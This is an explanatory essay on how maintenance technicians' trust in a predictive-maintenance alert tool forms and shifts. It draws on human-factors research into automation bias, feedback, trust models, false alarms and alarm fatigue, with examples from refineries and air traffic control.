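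The study begins in March 2021, when technicians were already used to the tool and any effect of early false alarms and surprise breakdowns on their opinion of it had already happened. Harris and Yellen estimate one set of beliefs for the following twenty months, so the study doesn't show whether technicians were still changing their minds. To check whether the tool itself changed, they added the calendar week to the model that reproduces the alerts. This barely improved the model, which suggests that the supplier wasn't updating the software.

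The estimates also pool several hundred technicians, so a 36.6 percent repair rate could mean that every technician acts on about a third of alerts, or that about a third of technicians always act and the rest never do. These cases would need different remedies. Harris planned a follow-up in 2023 on whether the tool helps experienced or inexperienced technicians more, and he listed it as work in progress in July 2025.

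### Deferring too much

Technicians can also go wrong by following the tool when they should have checked for themselves. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is relying on a system's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice. A technician makes an omission error if she overlooks a falling coolant level because there is no alert, and a commission error if she replaces a sound cylinder head because of an alert, even though every reading looks normal.

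Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency. Automation bias occurred in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems mainly by where people direct their attention. On that account, technicians with other trucks to fix can become complacent whatever their opinion of the tool.

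A technician with a queue of repairs works under these conditions. She saves the fleet money by leaving a truck alone when there is no alert, but a complacent technician would do the same. Whether this is good reliance or complacency depends on how many failures the tool misses and what those failures cost. In the truck simulation, the extra breakdowns cost $60 per truck per year and the avoided repairs saved $300. If each breakdown had cost five times as much and technicians had behaved the same way, the extra breakdowns would have cancelled out the saving. A truck breakdown usually means a tow and a late delivery, but a helicopter gearbox failure can be much more serious.

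The same people can defer to AI both too much and too little. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They underweighted the predictions more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. If technicians are similar, some of them override good alerts because they are too sure of their own diagnosis, and improving their opinion of the tool would do little to change that. However, mechanics are trained for their work, so their confidence may be better founded than that of the online fact-checkers.

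Agarwal and colleagues then worked out that the best division of labour for their task was to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and have people decide the uncertain ones with access to the AI's full prediction. PredictFix instead leaves every decision to the technician and shows her only a severity label.

A better system may also make people more careless. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick on an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability behind 44 job applications. Mollick says recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The truck fleet's technicians, by contrast, made better decisions with a good tool than with none. They had also used the tool for at least a year on familiar machines, while the recruiters were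 doing an unfamiliar task.

### Do overrides pay?

The truck data show that the technicians' decisions improved overall, but not whether a technician who overrides an alert does better than one who obeys it. To find that out, researchers need cases in which the override sometimes takes effect and sometimes doesn't. The nearest field evidence comes from shops.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a working paper by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports on a retailer of car replacement parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions, although the effect varied over a product's life cycle. George Mason University's summary of the study, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), argues that merchants do have useful private information but that the retailer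 was collecting it in the wrong way. Merchants might choose which products to stock, and the algorithm could then use those choices to distribute the stock between stores. The summary also cautions that the result may not hold in other industries.

According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers in another field experiment overrode an automatic ordering system by repeatedly postponing orders it recommended and rushing to place orders it did not. Technicians may behave similarly, putting off the repair an alert calls for and then doing one that nothing in the data calls for. Harris and Yellen found that the second habit had been the expensive one in their fleet, and that it became less common once the tool arrived.

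Evidence from other professions gives little reason to expect that a prediction tool will automatically help. Harris and Yellen cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, and two studies that found no improvement in outcomes such as public safety or incarceration rates when judges used risk assessment tools. Truck repair may be an easier case because technicians see the same trucks week after week and can put a dollar cost on a breakdown. A judge may see a defendant only once and has to weigh goals that people dispute.

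Retail results don't transfer directly to repair either. Merchants have private information about what customers will buy, while technicians know about things PredictFix leaves out, such as a driver's complaint, a part on back order or a delivery that cannot wait. Some overrides are therefore necessary, but the retail evidence doesn't show how many. A fleet could find out by randomly choosing half of the alerts that technicians want to ignore, repairing those trucks anyway, and comparing costs and breakdowns with the other half. The existing truck records can't replace such a trial, because technicians chose which alerts to ignore.

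## How each outcome changes a maintainer's trust

A technician's decision to obey or ignore an alert also determines what she learns about it. A repair usually destroys the evidence of whether the alert was right, as with the Apache gearbox, but if she lets a truck run, she often finds out within days. Her opinion of the tool therefore depends on her own habits as well as on its accuracy.

### What the technician gets to see

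Suppose an overheating alert suggests that a truck's water pump may be failing. What the technician sees next depends on the pump's condition and on what she does.

| | She replaces the pump | She lets the truck run |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump is failing (correct alert)** | The truck runs normally. The old pump may or may not show damage. | The truck breaks down soon after the alert. |
| **Pump is sound (false alarm)** | The truck runs normally. The old pump looks healthy. | Nothing happens, and she may forget the alert. |

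When a maintainer replaces a pump because of an alert, she can only tell whether the replacement prevented a breakdown or was unnecessary by inspecting the old pump. A cracked housing is obvious, but a bearing with a few weeks of life left can look healthy to someone with four more trucks waiting. Following a false alarm therefore gives her clear evidence against the tool, while following a correct alert gives her weak evidence for it and sometimes looks like another false alarm.

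Suppose a technician gets ten alerts, six of them correct, and repairs all ten trucks. None breaks down, and only one of the old parts has visible damage, so the tool seems to her to have been right once in ten, although its precision is 60 percent. A colleague who ignores the same ten alerts sees six breakdowns, each shortly after an alert, and hardly notices the four false alarms. The colleague has much stronger evidence that the tool works, but the company has to pay for six tows. This is one-sided feedback, in which each technician sees only the outcomes of her own choices. As a result, the technician who uses an accurate tool properly gets a worse impression of it than the one who ignores it.

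The colleague learns this only if she still reads the alerts. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do, and their trust has no chance to grow. A technician who no longer opens alerts may think the tool missed a breakdown that it had predicted.

Where a test exists, the technician can check the alert before the repair. If a pressure test finds the leak, she knows that the alert was right without waiting for a breakdown. Otherwise the best evidence comes from the workshop that strips down the removed part. If the workshop finds damage in five of the six bad parts and tells her, her count of correct alerts rises from one in ten to five in ten, close to the true six.

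That correction depends on the result reaching the person who removed the part, perhaps weeks later, with a note of which alert prompted the job. The workshop can also pass a faulty part, and a wrong "no fault found" could do more harm than the technician misjudging the part at a glance, because a bench test carries more authority.

People learn little about an advisor when nobody tells them how its advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot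 persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent. Each person had only five conversations, and a chatbot can argue its case while an alert cannot. But a technician is in a similar position to the group without feedback when a repair makes it impossible to see whether the machine would have failed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback used rules of thumb, which led them to rely on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

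### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how such experiences add up. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. Two counts, α and β, define the distribution. Each success adds a weight *s* to α, and each failure adds a weight *f* to β. The expected trust is

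trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A technician who has heard good things about the tool might start with counts of 8 and 2, as if she had already seen ten alerts and eight had been right. Her trust is then 0.80. If she obeys ten alerts and the workshop confirms one, the counts become 9 and 11 at equal weights of 1, and her trust falls to 0.45. If the workshop confirms five, the counts become 13 and 7, and her trust falls to 0.65. A colleague who starts with the same counts but ignores the same alerts ends at 0.70 if she remembers all ten, and at 0.88 if she forgets the four false alarms.

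With enough experience the starting counts stop mattering. If the tool succeeds in a share *r* of cases, trust settles at

long-run trust = (r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

In the truck fleet, where 14 percent of alerts were correct, a technician's long-run trust is 0.14 if correct alerts and false alarms carry equal weight and the outcome of every alert is known. If false alarms count double, it is about 0.075. The average repair in that fleet was worth doing when the chance of a breakdown exceeded about 11.5 percent, so a technician with trust of 0.14 would do the average repair after an alert, while one with trust of 0.075 would leave the truck on the road.

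A technician who starts with a trust of 0.80 and sees about 61 high-severity alerts in her first year, eight or nine of them confirmed, would end the year at 0.23. Each new outcome changes her trust less than the one before. Her first false alarm lowers it by 0.07, and one at the end of the year lowers it by about 0.003.

Guo and Yang built the model to match three findings from earlier research: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with repeated use. They tested it on 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70 to 90 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. From the detector's record and every tenth rating, the model predicted each person's other ratings with a typical error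 of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. For most participants, the best fit gave failures more weight than successes. The model was less accurate with fewer ratings. Its error rose to 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials, and workshops don't ask technicians to rate their trust in a tool even that often.

### What the count leaves out

In the model, every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the person learns it at once. Guo and Yang list both assumptions as limitations, and neither holds in repair work. A half-worn bearing doesn't clearly confirm or refute a failure prediction, and the strip-down report may come a month later.

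Which events the technician counts also matters. The drone study counted correct silence as a success too. If a truck technician did the same for every uneventful week, the fleet's tool would score about 0.96, compared with 0.14 if she counted only alerts. Both are correct, but 0.96 bears on reliance and 0.14 on compliance.

The model also leaves out stakes, so a false alarm that wastes five minutes adds as much to β as one that wastes a day and causes a missed delivery. People seem to weigh the two differently. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that could hand back control. When heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threatened loss of pay raised the risk, the drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often. The swerves also gave drivers a reason to doubt the car, so the drop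 in trust doesn't measure the effect of stakes alone.

The model also leaves out hearsay. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. Gossip in a depot could also lower trust, for example if a technician who wasted a Saturday on a false alarm told six others who never saw the alert. Later modellers have tried to include this effect. *TIP* (2023) is a model for teams of several people and several robots, in which trust can spread from one teammate to another.

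Finally, people care whether they can predict errors, which a count of errors doesn't capture. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large fault with a constant error. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it. A technician who knows that one alert always appears on long climbs may discount it there and keep trusting it elsewhere.

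### Faults on a simulated plant

None of the experiments on how trust changes from one outcome to the next included working maintainers. The participants were students, paid online participants, drivers and specialists in other fields. The truck fleet's records cover working technicians, but they give only one average set of beliefs for twenty months.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the design of the classic experiment by Lee and Moray (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

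Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both temporary and lasting faults spread over several trials. The time-series model he developed with Moray calculates trust from its previous level, the plant's output and the occurrence of faults. Trust also did not fully recover once the pump improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic control worked. A technician who no longer reads alerts has the same problem.

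A fault in one controller did not lower the plant operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. If technicians respond the same way, a run of bad coolant alerts may not lower their trust in cylinder head alerts. The result may not carry over, though, because the operators could see separate pumps, while technicians see different alerts from one product under one name.

Operators' use of automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee's model combined these two factors with a fixed bias for each person, and explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In 1994, Lee and Moray reported that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to work by hand otherwise.

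Lee also found that operators checked distrusted controllers more often. They had to, because the milk kept flowing whether or not they trusted the pump. An alert is easier to neglect, since a technician who distrusts it can usually do nothing without consequences.

### Whether losses outweigh gains

Researchers commonly say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two images they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose an image, saw a computer's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

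| Participant's first choice | Computer's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Advice that corrected a participant's mistake raised trust more than advice that confirmed what they already thought. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the participant followed it into an error than when they stuck to their own correct answer. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases. These results suggest that a maintainer's trust rises little after an alert about a leak she has already spotted, and falls less after a false alarm if she catches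 it before ordering the part.

The threefold difference could arise even if people judge machines fairly. In Guo and Yang's model with equal weights for successes and failures, someone whose trust is 0.80 loses four times as much trust from a failure as she gains from a success, because she expected a success and so learns more from a failure. At a trust of 0.20, she gains four times as much from a confirmed alert as she loses from a false alarm.

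Final trust levels are better evidence. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the group with 70 percent reliability, 74 at 80 percent and 82 at 90 percent. If people had given successes and failures equal weight, trust would have ended near 70, 80 and 90. By the long-run formula, failures weighed between about 1.4 and 2 times as much as successes. This estimate is rough, because a trust rating isn't a probability and people's starting attitudes may still have affected their ratings after 40 trials. Still, it makes the assumption that failures count double look reasonable.

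More recent work suggests that the balance depends on what people have to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the truth after each judgement. Some saw an overconfident AI, some an underconfident one, and some an AI that was more often right when it stated low confidence. Participants adjusted both their general trust in the AI and how much weight they gave its stated confidence. They learned at different rates from its right and wrong answers, and learned most from the most informative errors in their own expectations. With the overconfident AI, the share of correct judgements rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten.

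That is fast, and it depended on feedback after every trial. A technician in the truck fleet needs about ten months to see 50 high-severity alerts, and for many of them her own repairs prevent her from learning whether the predicted failure would have happened.

### First impressions

In Guo and Yang's model, the order of events does not affect trust. Ten confirmed alerts followed by ten false alarms leave the same counts as the reverse. In experiments, order did matter for people who knew the subject.

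Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, recruited people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, and novices who were mostly computing students. They analysed data from 111 participants, who each reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals labelled by a simulated classifier. Everyone saw the same pictures, 21 of them mislabelled, but half saw all the correctly labelled pictures first and half saw all the mislabelled ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

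The order of correct and incorrect labels strongly affected the experienced participants but barely affected the novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, as 21 of 28 reported afterwards. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it stayed low. Only 8 of 27 said their trust had grown, and 11 expressed strong distrust. One noticed the improvement but did not trust the classifier more because the early mistakes had been "too scandalous". The two experienced groups also estimated the classifier's accuracy differently, although it was the same for both.

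Maintainers resemble the experienced group because they can recognise a bad diagnosis when they have the part in their hands. If they react similarly, a tool deployed with an untuned threshold could lose its most skilled users in the first month. However, the study tested an extreme case, with 47.5 percent accuracy and every error in one block, and the session lasted about 20 minutes.

Holland and Neyedli (2025) got a similar result in a longer experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. They had 80 people judge 300 times whether an image was mostly orange or mostly blue, with advice from an automated assistant. For one group, the assistant's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50. Participants learned the right answer every time. The group that started with a reliable assistant trusted it more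 throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as the reliability did. But participants' results rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, especially in the group that started with a reliable one, which was evidently still taking its advice as it got worse.

Ebinger and colleagues found no such effect of timing. On each driver's third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered fully, and early swerves reduced it no more than late ones. But the drivers had already completed two drives of about 15 minutes each with the system, so even the early swerves were not their first impression of it.

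### Whether trust settles, and for whom

Most of the drone participants' ratings moved around at first and then settled, as the model predicts. In a workshop, settled trust can be slow to adjust when the tool changes. Suppose the supplier doubles the training data and precision rises from 14 to 50 percent in the second year. The technician who ended her first year at 0.23 would end the second at only 0.36, even with full feedback and equal weights, because the first year's wrong predictions still count. People who forget old outcomes would adapt faster, but the ratings of Holland and Neyedli's participants didn't adapt at all.

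Not everyone follows the average pattern. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers behaved roughly as the model predicts, oscillators' trust kept swinging, and disbelievers' trust stayed low whatever the detector did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Li and Steyvers found that 44 percent of participants whose AI had reversed confidence failed to learn its pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

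People with similar training can differ in how much they trust a prediction. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, showed a forecast of food prices to four professionals in farming and food, all experienced with predictive modelling. Two trusted it and two did not, and the gap persisted as they saw more of the model's data and uncertainty. When the forecast for one country diverged from another's prices, the two sceptics blamed the model, while one of the others thought that particular events in the country might explain it. Four people are too few to show how common such differences are, but two mechanics inspecting a healthy-looking pump after an alert could easily disagree in the same way, one concluding that the alert was false and the other that she caught the fault early.

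Small initial differences in trust can also grow. Lee and See point out that an operator with slightly more trust may switch the automation on and see it work, while another stays on manual control and sees no evidence that would change her mind. With failure alerts this effect is less predictable, because acting on an alert can prevent the failure that would have confirmed it. A technician who trusts the tool at first may lose that trust after removing several parts that look healthy, while one who doubts it but keeps reading the alerts may come to trust it after they correctly predict two breakdowns.

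## What repeated false alarms do

A single false alarm barely reduces a technician's trust in a tool, but after fifty she may hardly look at its alerts. The repair log will show that she rarely acts on them, but not why. She may be getting more alerts than she has time for, or so few of them may be true that she sees no point in checking. People call both alarm fatigue, but they are separate problems, and adding a mechanic mainly helps with the first.

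### Too many alerts

Refineries and chemical plants have written guidance on the maximum number of alerts (called alarms) one person should get. The main documents are Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA; fourth edition, 2024) and the American standard ISA-18.2. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) Safety Centre, sets out targets drawn from these documents and the international alarm standard.

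| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant running steadily | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, plant upset | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading recover. If alarms come twice as fast, she will have handled 48 and have 48 waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, even if every alarm is true.

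The IChemE Safety Centre also treats a high alarm rate during steady running as a sign that operators will stop believing alarms and start habitually ignoring them, but it gives no measurements for this. A steadily running plant should need few alarms, so a high rate probably means that many are unnecessary. Operators could come to ignore alarms for that reason as much as because of their number.

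The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is a clearer case of alarm volume as the problem. In the last 11 minutes before it, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarized the official investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The summary lists several things that made the operators' response less effective, including the excessive number of alarms, a control valve that had closed while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The plant really was in trouble, and even operators who believed every alarm would have had only 2.4 seconds for each, so distrust of the alarms can't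 explain much of what went wrong.

The two problems are harder to separate at the Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998 and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, operators there routinely ignored alarms. They got 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident, which was plainly a flood. The daily rate was poor by the standards, but a person can look at one alarm every four minutes, so operators may have ignored them more because the alarms rarely mattered than because there were too many.

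The truck fleet's fault codes also exceed the limits. The median truck produces 136 codes a month, so a technician with 30 to 60 trucks gets between 4,100 and 8,200, or four to eight every ten minutes over 21 eight-hour shifts. The real load is probably heavier, because Harris and Yellen say a truck typically produces 10 codes a day, more than twice the median truck's rate.

Unlike a control-room operator, a technician can let fault codes wait, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust its figures. But spending even one minute on each code would take 68 to 136 hours of a 168-hour working month. Nobody can do that and also repair trucks, so technicians have to ignore most codes, whatever they think of them.

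PredictFix largely removes the problem of too many alerts, since a technician with 45 trucks gets only slightly more than one high-severity alert a week. Even so, most of these alerts don't lead to a repair that week. Their low precision could be the reason, since their number is very unlikely to be.

### Too few true ones

In air traffic control, a short-term conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, examined 315 of these alerts from a West African control centre and found that 313 were false. They came only about once a day over 11 months. Even so, 73 percent of the study's 26 controllers said the alerts added to their workload.

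Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, after the fable. The term comes from Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then called it off. When he repeated the warning, they showed weaker bodily signs of fear. These experiments measured fear, though, and a maintainer can respond to an alert without being afraid.

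Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding main task. The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were true. The rest tended to answer all of them or none.

When a maintainer cannot check whether an alarm is true, matching is right less often than always choosing the response that is more likely to be right. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the same. If 75 percent of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75 percent of the time. Answering a random three in four is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time, because the alarms she skips are as likely to be true as the ones she answers. If 25 percent of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75 percent of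 the time and matching is right 62.5 percent of the time. When mistakes differ in cost, the repair rule for trucks applies, and it also gives the same answer for every alert with the same precision and repair cost.

Matching would also cancel the benefit of a more sensitive tool. At the fleet's high-severity threshold, alerts preceded 36 of 170 breakdowns with a precision of 14 percent. Technicians who answered 14 percent of alerts at random would prevent about five. In the illustrative loose setting, alerts preceded 85 breakdowns with a precision of 5 percent, and matching technicians would prevent four or five. About the same number of trucks would be towed, even though the detection rate had more than doubled.

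The fleet's technicians did better than matching. They made repairs after 36.6 percent of high-severity alerts, more than twice the measured precision. They could look at the sensor data as well as the alert, while a student with only an alarm has to guess.

### When false alarms make people doubt silence

When a tool raises many false alarms but misses no failures, low compliance and full reliance are appropriate. A technician could doubt every alert and still safely leave alone any truck without one.

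Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people separate compliance from reliance in this way. Their technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, was published as a journal article in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge had left its safe range, and press a key if it had. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 half-minute trials.

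One group of students had no help, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had an alarm that was right 60 percent of the time. Its errors were all misses for one group and all false alarms for the other, 32 in each case. The researchers told students whether the alarm was imperfect and which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Misses only | False alarms only |
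|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Time to report it after a true alarm (seconds) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |

The unaided group heard no alarm, but its figure in the second row comes from the same trials. Students with false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They took four times as long to confirm a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm, because they went back to the gauge and worked out the answer themselves. Checking protected them to some extent, since they agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and only 35 percent of the false ones, far better than matching. Students whose alarm only missed failures answered true alarms as fast as those with the perfect alarm, so misses did not lower their compliance.

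In the false-alarm group, the alarm never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Surprisingly, their joystick control before any alarm was poor, with an average error of 243, against roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were watching the gauge unnecessarily, so false alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance. The group with misses, which did have reason to watch the gauge, had an error of 182, and its difference from the false-alarm group could be due to chance.

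Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm group heard many more alarms, and the interruptions alone may have disrupted the joystick task. False alarms could also lower people's opinion of the whole system, because people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss. Or the students may have watched the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm faster, not because they distrusted the silence. Their final answers fit this last explanation. On silent trials, they agreed with the silence 92 percent of the time, about the same as students with the perfect alarm (93 percent).

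The study had about eight students in each group and false alarms on 80 percent of the trials without a failure, so its exact figures mean little for a workshop. Earlier work supports the direction of the effect. In a simulated drone flight, eye-tracking showed that pilots looked at the raw gauges more when false alarms were frequent. Other experimenters have also found the reverse crossover, in which misses slightly lower compliance.

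For a maintainer, watching the gauge means opening up engines or scanning temperature readings on trucks without an alert. If false alarms led technicians to do this, PredictFix would lose most of its value, which came from avoided repairs. Yet the fleet's needless repairs fell even though most of its high-severity alerts were false. Either false alarms have only a weak effect on checking when they come about once a week, or something else kept technicians from over-checking, such as a lack of time or being able to cite the missing alert as an excuse.

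### From one indicator to the rest

A maintainer usually gets more than one type of alert. If the coolant alerts are unreliable, she can discount those and keep acting on the cylinder head alerts, or she can lower her opinion of the whole tool. Psychologists call the second response system-wide trust.

Suppose a technician gets 50 coolant alerts in a year, two of them true, and 10 cylinder head alerts, five of them true. Precision is 4 percent for the coolant alerts, 50 percent for the cylinder head alerts, and about 12 percent overall. If a repair costs a fifth as much as a breakdown, acting on an alert saves money only when precision is above 20 percent. A technician who tracks the precision of each alert type would therefore make a repair after every cylinder head alert and prevent five failures, while one who tracks only the overall precision would ignore every alert.

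*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) reports that false alarms and misses by automation in a simulated aviation task affected compliance with and reliance on indicators other than the faulty one. In Lee's pasteurisation plant, by contrast, distrust was limited to the faulty controller, perhaps because operators could see that the machines were separate, whereas a row of similar warning lights looks like one product.

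Many maintenance tools present different types of alert in the same way. PredictFix, for example, gives technicians two severity labels instead of a record for each alert type. Diack and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sound in air traffic control. If a false conflict alert makes the same noise as the alarms for low altitude or restricted airspace, controllers could come to disregard all of them. The researchers did not observe this happening.

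### Controllers who kept responding

The best field test of the cry-wolf effect found almost no sign of it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at American control centres that handle aircraft between airports. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, and the rate ranged from 28 to 58 percent across centres. If the cry-wolf effect were present, controllers at the centres with the highest rates should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

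Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and no delay in responses. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that centres with higher false alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. Response rates alone would have suggested alarm fatigue at the centres with the most false alerts, but controllers there were ignoring alerts that they should ignore.

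Studies for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, found a similar pattern, with higher rates of useless alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62 percent of conflict alerts at centres that handle flights between airports were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. *Safer Skies*, an article about FAA work in UXPA's usability magazine, gives a range of 81 to 97 percent for the two types. Controllers left a large percentage of alerts unanswered, and none of these cases led to a violation of safety rules.

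The figures differ partly because a nuisance alert can be correct. If a controller sees two aircraft converging and turns one of them, an alert that sounds before the turn takes effect is correct but useless to her. The same happens in a workshop when the tool flags a leak that a mechanic has already found and ordered a hose for. The alert takes a minute of her attention but may raise her trust in the tool a little.

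Some air navigation providers, however, have switched off their safety systems completely because of nuisance alerts, according to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. Managers there gave up on the alerts, which studies of individual controllers' response times could not detect.

### What separates the controllers from the students

The share of alarms that were false can't by itself explain why students slowed down and controllers did not, because it was almost the same for both groups. In the false-alarm group of Dixon and colleagues, 40 of 72 alarms (56 percent) were true, compared with 55 percent at the control centres.

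Controllers are already watching the aircraft and have usually formed a view of a conflict before the alert, so they can check the alert with a glance. The students had to interrupt another task and do arithmetic. Controllers can also see why a false alert occurred, for instance because two aircraft were converging until one levelled off as planned. Understanding the cause lets them predict the next false alert, and predictable errors hurt trust less. Controllers also have professional training and responsibility for real aircraft, while the students were earning $9 an hour plus bonuses.

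Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations, but one result from the control centres suggests that the independent check matters. When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to picture, controllers behaved more like the students. They relied more on the alerting system, waiting for the alert because they could not see the problem themselves, but they complied with it less, meaning they were less ready to act when the alert came.

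Some maintenance alerts are easy to check and others are not. A mechanic who gets a coolant leak alert can look under the truck for a puddle, but a cracked gear inside a sealed gearbox gives her nothing to look at, and checking it may take a day. False leak alerts should therefore do little damage to trust, while the same number of false gearbox alerts could lead a workshop to ignore them all. Predictive alerts also tend to be harder to check. Bock, Brotherton and colleagues (2006) point out in *On false alarm mitigation* that false alarms are especially troublesome in condition-based maintenance because the system has to detect faults while their signs are still faint. Faint signs also leave a mechanic less to see when she checks.

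### Airlines and repair shops

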